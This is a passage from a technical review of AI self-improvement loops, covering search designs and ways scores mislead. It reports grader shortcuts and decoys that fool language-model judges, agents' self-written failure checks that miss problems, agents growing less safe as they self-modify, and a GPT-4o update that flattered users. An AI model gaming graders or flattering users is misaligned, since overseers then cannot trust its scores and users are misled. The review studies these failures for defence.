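*SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans et al., 2026) compares several searches that use the same model to propose prompts. Best-of-N runs a single round, writing N revisions of the starting prompt and keeping the best. Greedy search repeats this round from one prompt and beam search from several, and in the versions compared, the revisions always replace their parents. An elitist beam keeps a parent if it scores higher than its revisions.

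The elitist beam beat the best version of best-of-N by 3.7 points on SST-5, a sentiment-classification test. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its 1.3-point lead was within the noise. On ARC-Challenge, another science test, all the strategies scored within a point of one another. Acharya and colleagues did not give the searches equal compute. More samples probably don't explain the whole lead, though, because raising N from 1 to 15 barely changed the best-of-N results.

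A beam can also get stuck, just as a single line can. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, a beam that kept its four highest-scoring prompts stayed near 21 percent for all 13 steps. When Acharya and colleagues reserved at least one place for a prompt with a different parent, the score passed 92 percent by the fourth step. This result may be unusual. Three optimizers raised the same model from 26 percent to about 90 percent or more on BBH, which suggests that the starting prompt lacked one crucial instruction, perhaps about the answer format. On other benchmarks, reserving places for variety mattered much less.

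### The effects of samples, memory and selection

Population methods often differ from a single line of descent in how many candidates they test, which earlier candidates they remember and how they choose parents. Chang's experiments help separate these effects. With five rounds, increasing the candidates per round from 4 to 8, 16 and 24 raised success on Pen, a task for two robot hands, from 60 percent to 75, 90 and 95 percent. A method that tests more candidates could easily perform better for this reason alone.

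The number of rounds a search divides its samples into also matters. In Chang's experiments, five rounds of 8 candidates beat three rounds of 16 on all three tasks tested, despite using 40 candidates instead of 48. Ma and colleagues found that two rounds of 16 beat a single round of 32. But when the BIRD researchers divided a budget of 16 Eureka candidates in different ways, it made little difference on seven of ten tasks. A single round did worst on three of the harder tasks, where feedback from earlier attempts was more useful.

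To study memory, Chang and colleagues changed the size of R2E's shared pool without changing the number of candidates. Success on Pen was 82 percent with a pool of 3 reward functions, 90 percent with 5, 80 percent with 8, 73 percent with 12 and 56 percent with 16. Success on the other three tasks was also highest with a pool of 5 and lowest with 16. R2E often pairs the best reward function with a random one from the rest of the pool, so a larger pool means weaker parents. Drawing the second function by score instead of at random might prevent some of this harm.

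Chang and colleagues also replaced the pool with the best reward function from the previous round, as in Eureka, and performance fell on both tasks they tested. They didn't test a pool of one, which would always return to the best reward function so far, so simple rollback might provide most of the pool's benefit.

Selection rules are hard to judge because few experiments change only the rule. A less greedy rule made almost no difference in Li's experiments, a difference of about 10 percent in Yuksekgonul's program search, and a twofold difference in GEPA's gains.

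### When each design is the better choice

If each test takes a lot of time or compute, a single line with rollback is a sensible default. Forty training runs allow five rounds with eight candidates each on one line, but only two candidates per line in each round if they are split across four lines. A population is more practical when a test takes seconds, as in program search, because it can keep many alternatives and still develop each one for many rounds.

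Local optima are the strongest reason to use a population. Suppose 30 percent of first drafts can lead to a good design and the rest are dead ends. One line will succeed at most 30 percent of the time, however long it runs. With four independent lines, the chance that at least one succeeds is up to 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76 percent. But if a good design takes 15 training runs to develop, a budget of 40 runs split equally among four lines gives each only 10, which is too few. Independent restarts protect against dead ends without islands or crossover, so a more complex population is worth using only if it outperforms them.

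During the search, a single line can stall after a lucky score, because later versions are rolled back when they fail to beat it. A population can continue from other parents. This matters when searching for reward functions because training is noisy. In MLREF's final test on Shadow Hand, five policies trained with the same reward function averaged 11.75 with a standard deviation of 9.69. A population doesn't prevent luck from deciding the final choice, so finalists should be retested in either design.

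Testing many candidates at once on parallel hardware saves time, and a single line can do this as well as a population. REvolve's driving experiment took about 50 hours per generation on 16 graphics processors, or about 15 days for seven generations. Training the same 112 policies one at a time would take nearly eight months at that speed. Eureka also tests 16 candidates at once, so it gets the same benefit without maintaining a population. A population makes better use of the hardware when training times vary widely, because a free processor can start training a new candidate from any parent, while a single line has to wait for the slowest candidate in its batch.

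A developer can start with one line of descent and switch to another candidate if it stalls, provided the loop saves the other candidates. If each revision normally has a 10 percent chance of beating the incumbent, 30 failures in a row would happen only about 4 percent of the time. After such a run, starting from a different saved candidate is probably a better use of the remaining budget than continuing to revise the same one.

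## What a score that never falls leaves unprotected

A self-improvement loop protects only the score it measures, whether it follows one lineage of versions or many. Even if that score had no random error, the system could still get worse, because the score may measure the wrong thing or leave out something people need.

### Scores with a time limit

Most agent benchmarks stop a task after a fixed time and count it as failed. Moser and colleagues prove that this alone can send a loop backwards. Their construction uses 2k tasks and a series of programs numbered from 0 to k. Program i answers i of the tasks correctly and at once, and answers another i wrongly. On all the others, it waits until just after the time limit and then gives the right answer. If the true score counts every right answer, however late, then

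timed score = i

true score = 2k − i.

Each update makes one slow task fast and breaks another. With ten tasks (k = 5), some of the programs compare as follows:

| Program | Right, in time | Right, too late | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The timed score rises in every round, from 0 to k, while the true score falls from 2k to k. A keep-best rule accepts every update. A cap on regressions wouldn't stop them, because the tasks that each update breaks had already timed out and counted as failures. Fresh tasks with the same time limit wouldn't reveal the loss either.

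The proposition shows that such a decline is possible, not that it is common. But real agents do succeed slowly on some tasks. The 100 skills that Zeng and colleagues tested on Terminal-Bench had an average success rate of 49.2 percent with a two-hour limit and 39.7 percent with the benchmark's original limits. About a fifth of the successes therefore came too late to count under the original limits, and a loop that selected under those limits could lose them without any drop in its score. This loss matters only if a late answer is still useful to the user.

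Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally re-testing with a longer limit. If a loop adds one evaluation with ten times the usual limit every tenth round, its total evaluation time at most doubles. The loop can then return to the last version that did well on the long test. The longer limit has to exceed the delay, though. It is also still unknown how fast the loss could grow if the proposing model adapted to the schedule.

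### Gains that come from one sentence

A grader's format rules can also reward the wrong thing. Suppose a grader accepts 0.25 but not 1/4. A model that solves 70 percent of the problems but writes half of its correct answers as fractions scores 35 percent. Adding "write answers as decimals" to its prompt raises the score to 70 percent, though the model solves no more problems than before.

Zeng and colleagues found this pattern behind many of the largest gains from self-improvement methods. They audited results on twelve benchmarks with three models, including prompts and skills released with GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite. For each result, they added to the original agent only the one-sentence instruction that seemed most responsible for the gain. In the 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, that instruction recovered a median of 90 percent of the gain. Usually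 it suited a grader that credited only one answer format, or suited a version of the benchmark that differed from the official one.

They then repaired the evaluations, either by restoring the official version or grading answers on meaning, and rescored the same prompts and skills. The median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. On four of the benchmarks, they also reran the searches under the repaired evaluations, and the gains did not come back.

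An acceptance test does not protect against this. A format rule raises scores on nearly every task at once, so its gain easily passes a significance test, and the gain persists on new tasks if the same grader scores them. Zeng and colleagues see this as further support for their hypothesis, since a shortcut may be the only change with an effect large enough to detect in a noisy evaluation.

The audit covered only the largest gains, so it doesn't show that smaller gains also come from shortcuts. On several benchmarks, the original agent scored so high after the repair that little room remained for any real gain. A format rule can be useful to someone who needs that format, but a developer can write one in a minute, and doing so before the loop starts gives the later gains a fair baseline. Reading a sample of the answers the grader marked wrong would often be enough to find the rule.

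### Judges that accept decoys

Grading by meaning usually requires another language model, which can also make mistakes. In a test of his prompt-rewriting loop, Kong planted 11 decoys (candidates designed to exploit the grader) alongside a genuine improvement. A 32-billion-parameter judge model kept 8 of the 11 decoys and never chose the genuine improvement. A deterministic check, a fixed program that compares each output with a stored reference, kept no decoys and chose the genuine improvement in every run.

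With only 11 decoys, the judge's long-run acceptance rate could be anywhere from 39 to 94 percent, and the check's could be as high as 28 percent. The trial also doesn't show that fixed programs are safe in general. For example, a fixed program that credits only one answer format will mark correct answers in other formats wrong every time.

*Vibe Building* (2026) reports a larger test, on a system that designs building structures. Its loop normally accepts a design only after checking the output of a simulator. When a language model judged the designs without that output, the system declared 49.4 percent of them acceptable, but only 20.6 percent were, so 58 percent of its acceptances were false. A stronger judge from outside the loop did no better, at 57 percent. With the simulator-based check, the share declared acceptable matched the share that were, at 77.8 percent. The judge probably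 failed mainly because it lacked information, which a more capable model can't make up for.

A developer can measure how far to trust a judge. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) compared a language-model judge with a program that inspects the database after simulated airline customer-service conversations. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.70 with the program's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the score of a judge that always gives the same verdict. The judge passed about 10 percent of the failed conversations and rejected 21 percent of the successful ones. All four of its false passes came from repeated attempts at the same task, so running that task more often would have repeated the error instead of averaging it out.

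A judge can also stop working without any sign of it. On the platform that Wang and Qi help run, a judge decided whether a set of training data was varied enough to use. It was instructed to penalize data drawn mostly from a few tasks, but in the deployed setup it returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were. Wang and Qi tested 37 configurations, and the same thing happened in 9 of them. All 9 used the smallest of three judge models, but so did 33 of the 37 overall.

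Two remedies worked. One is to remove the property the judge is supposed to measure and check whether the score changes, which takes only a few calls. The other is to replace a vague criterion with a numerical rule. When the instructions capped the score at 0.10 for any dataset with more than half its data from one task, the judge scored such a dataset at 0.10 or lower in all 30 runs. With the original wording, it did so in none of 30.

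Developers may also need to improve the evaluator as the candidates improve. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), a University of Cambridge article, describes a loop that keeps its evaluator fixed for a whole phase. A new evaluator can replace it at the end of the phase only if it does better on examples with trusted answers. The loop then deletes the old evaluator's scores, because scores from different evaluators aren't comparable. The best score can therefore fall when the evaluator changes, and the guarantee restarts from the new score. The article reports that a panel of AI agents accepted papers written by this system 1.78 to 1.86 times as often as those from earlier self-improving agents, so this comparison also depends on judges.

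### Abilities that nobody scores

Even a grader that is always right covers only the abilities it tests. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) found that models trained repeatedly on their own answers improved their pass@1 on benchmarks, but their answers became less varied and they got worse at unfamiliar kinds of problems. They called this pattern *self-improvement reversal*.

Pass@1 can hide a large loss of variety. Suppose one model solves every problem in half of its attempts, and its successor always solves 60 percent of the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@1 has risen from 50 to 60 percent. But with four attempts per problem, the first model solves 94 percent of the problems and the second still solves 60. If the next round trains on correct answers, the first model would be the better starting point because it can supply them for nearly every problem, but a keep-best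 rule based on pass@1 would choose the second. Many loops already generate several attempts per problem, so scoring them all would reveal the difference with little extra compute.

In *Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that their models improved on the kind of reasoning they had trained on but got worse on reasoning tasks from other domains. The weight changes were concentrated in layers that matter less for reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign of memorization.

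They recovered some of the lost ability by merging each trained model with the original. In its simplest form, merging averages the two sets of weights:

merged weights = (1 − m) × original weights + m × trained weights.

With m = 1 the result is the trained model, and with m = 0 it is a full rollback. Values in between give a partial rollback, so a developer doesn't have to give up the new skill to get the old ones back. But performance doesn't change in proportion to m, so the loop has to score the merged model like any other candidate. It also has to score the model on the other domains to find which value of m preserves performance there.

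A more general approach is to choose several measures to protect and reject any candidate that loses too much on any of them. As with MLREF's margin, the limit should apply to the total loss across rounds rather than the loss in each round, so that small losses can't build up.

More measures also mean more false alarms. With ten independent measures and a 5 percent false-alarm rate on each, the loop would reject about 40 percent of harmless candidates. Stricter thresholds would require many more tasks. A short list of abilities that users depend on is therefore better than a long list of everything a developer can measure.

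The ability to notice failure is easy to leave off the list. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write and repeatedly improve programs for tasks in five domains, and told them to include checks that would raise an alarm when something went wrong. The programs reached high scores, but when the environment changed, the checks missed half or more of the resulting failures in four of the five domains.

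The failures weren't especially hard to find or fix. A monitor built from records of normal runs caught most of them in three domains, and the agents usually repaired a failure once alerted to it. The strongest agent also wrote much better checks after learning that only those checks would call it back, so some of the gap came from what the agents knew about the purpose of the checks. Cao and colleagues recommend measuring both how high a system scores and whether it detects its own failures.

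### Improvements that stay on the benchmark

A loop can also overfit to the tasks it uses for selection, so its gains shrink or vanish on other tasks. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a gain carries over to more and less similar tasks. They let several methods improve the scaffold around Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 legal tasks, then tested the improved scaffolds on 40 other tasks from the same legal benchmark and on three different benchmarks of professional work. Meta-Harness, AHE, TTHE and HarnessX are earlier methods for improving scaffolds.

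| Scaffold | Tasks used in the search | New tasks, same benchmark | Average on three other benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| RRSI without its restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

Every method improved on new tasks from the same benchmark (middle column), by 1.6 to 2.3 points, so a developer who held back some legal tasks for a final test would have approved every method. Only the results on other benchmarks separated RRSI from the rest. New tasks from the same source can show whether an agent has memorized particular tasks, but they share the source's formats, tools and grading methods, so a developer needs tasks from other sources to learn whether a gain extends beyond that benchmark.

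RRSI had the lowest score of any improved scaffold on the tasks used in the search, so a keep-best rule choosing among these scaffolds would have ranked it last. But it beat the best earlier method on each of the three other benchmarks, by 2.2 to 3.5 points. Differences of a point or less among the earlier methods could easily be luck.

The method limits how strongly the search can respond to its own scores. At first, the proposing model may combine several edits in one candidate, but the number allowed falls as the search goes on, which makes it easier to tell which edit helped. The model also receives a record of every earlier attempt, so it doesn't keep testing ideas that have already failed. Before the loop scores a candidate, another model reads the changes and rejects the candidate if they mention specific tasks, names or answers, so it can't get an inflated score that influences later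 rounds.

A candidate that passes this screening must then satisfy

S′ ≥ S* − δ,

where S′ is its score, S* is the best score so far, and δ is the noise that Xia and colleagues measured by testing the original scaffold repeatedly. If its gain over the current scaffold is larger than δ, it also has to justify its cost:

increase in cost ≤ β₀ + β₁ × gain in score.

If β₀ allows 5 percent more text and β₁ allows another 4 percent for each point gained (invented numbers), a candidate that gains 3 points may use up to 17 percent more text. The loop also marks components for deletion if they haven't helped recently.

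Removing the limits on proposals lowered the average on the other benchmarks from 43.6 to 41.9, and removing the acceptance rules lowered it to 41.0. Some of the remaining gain comes from extra computation, because the RRSI scaffold processes 55 percent more text per task than the original.

The largest gain came in a separate coding experiment with a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. RRSI raised its score on Terminal-Bench, which the search used, by 14.1 points, and its score on SWE-bench Verified, which the search didn't use, by 2.2. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gains were 6.0 and 1.8 points. The largest gain on any benchmark outside the search was 4.7 points, with Opus on JobBench, a set of workplace tasks. Both models already solved more than three quarters of the SWE-bench tasks, which left them less room to improve there. Even so, most of a gain on the tasks used in a search may not carry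 over to other tasks, even with a method designed to prevent this.

*RSI-Opt* (2026), which describes a system in which agents learn better ways to train other models, shows why it also helps to test with several models. It reports that the improved instructions raised Claude Opus 5.5's summary score on the search tasks from 10.48 to 14.33, while its score on six held-out tasks fell from 5.22 to 4.87. That drop is small, and Opus improved on four of the six tasks, so it looks more like no gain than a loss. The same instructions raised GPT-5.5's held-out score from −0.36 to 3.11 and a third model's from 0.80 to 4.30. They evidently contained something that carried over to new tasks, and Opus may already have been doing much of it.

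Broader tests also give mixed results. *SelfImprove-Bench* (2026) measured gains at five distances from the tasks used for improvement and found them inconsistent across distances. *RecurSciBench* (2026) tested 24 improved versions of four scientific agent systems on 20 new tasks. Half did worse overall than the agents they came from, and the changes ranged from a loss of 3.3 percent to a gain of 2.6 percent.

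Each of the 24 also did worse on at least 8 of the 20 tasks, but an unchanged agent with slightly noisy scores would do worse on about 10 when tested again. The consistency within each system is more informative. All six versions of one system improved overall and all six of another declined, so whether gains carry over seems to depend on how the system improves itself.

### Safety losses behind an equal score

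A score can easily leave out safety, and selection can then favour less safe agents. An agent that asks for confirmation before deleting files may finish fewer tasks in time than one that deletes them without asking. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao and colleagues (2025) found widespread safety problems in agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflows, even with leading models. Some agents became less safe as they accumulated memories of past tasks, and some introduced security flaws when they created and reused tools.

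A loop can become less safe even when it tests every update correctly. *DoppelVet* (2026) examines pairs of updates that give a loop's own verifier identical evidence but behave differently in ways that matter for safety. For example, two edits might both make an agent clear temporary files when a disk is full, but one deletes only those files and the other empties the whole folder. If the test checks only that the temporary files are gone, both edits get a perfect score, and no acceptance rule based on that test can distinguish the safer one.

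*DoppelVet* constructs an alternative update that would satisfy the same verifier. Before the loop saves either update, the method runs both from the same starting state and compares what they do. The comparison shows the extra deletions, which someone reading only the log of the second edit might miss. Over ten generations of self-updates, this reduced the share of trajectories with a safety decline from 30.4 percent to 0.4 percent, and no decline remained at the end. These rates come from experiments designed to study the problem, so 30 percent isn't an estimate for ordinary loops.

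Rare harms are harder to find. A harm that occurs in one in 200 conversations has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in about 600 test conversations, and estimating its frequency would take many more. A loop that tests each candidate on 40 or 100 tasks will usually miss it. Developers can reduce this problem by writing tests that deliberately create the dangerous situation, which is rare in normal use.

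### What a rollback cannot undo

If an unsafe version reaches users, restoring the old one stops further harm but doesn't undo the actions already taken. Wang and Qi measured both effects on simulated airline tasks. Even when they changed nothing, about 8 percent of tasks had a different outcome when run again.

Restoring a saved prompt returned the agent's behaviour to normal, within random variation. Without a saved copy, generating a new edit meant to reverse the old one worked less well. After three such attempts, the share of tasks with the same outcome as before was on average 16 percentage points lower than random variation would explain. A loop therefore needs to keep the old version itself, not just a description of what changed.

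While the changes were live, they altered the outcomes of 17 percent of tasks, on top of the 8 percent that varied anyway. The 95 percent interval is wide, at 8 to 27 percent, and some of the altered outcomes were improvements. But restoring an agent's old prompt doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as cancelling someone's booking. At that rate, an agent that handles 1,000 conversations a day would produce about 510 altered outcomes in three days, or about 26 if only 5 percent of customers received the new version.

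Wang and Qi propose that a change go live without human approval only if the platform has kept the old version and has measured how well its verifier agrees with a trusted one. On their platform, changes to prompts, tools and skills can meet both conditions, while changes to model weights still need a person's approval. Their experiments tested only prompt changes and didn't establish how strong a verifier has to be. The rule doesn't cover actions the agent has already taken, which the platform has to log and reverse separately.

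OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 shows the same problem in a product with hundreds of millions of users. The new version flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it in ChatGPT on April 25 and began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day. People chose and released this update, but they relied on the same kind of evidence that an automatic loop uses.

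OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. The update did well in standard evaluations, and users who tried it in a small comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for flattery, and it launched the update because of the positive results.

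Most of the remedies above would have applied here. A protected measure of flattery could have blocked the release, and so could a rule that let testers stop it if they had doubts. User ratings couldn't serve as an independent check, because the model was learning to please those same users. OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat flattery as a reason to block a release even when the metrics looked good, and that it would add a trial phase for volunteers.

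A longer trial helps most with harms that build up slowly. People may enjoy one flattering conversation and rate it highly, but its effect on their decisions may take weeks to appear. In a short comparison based on ratings, the flattery would look like an improvement however many users took part.
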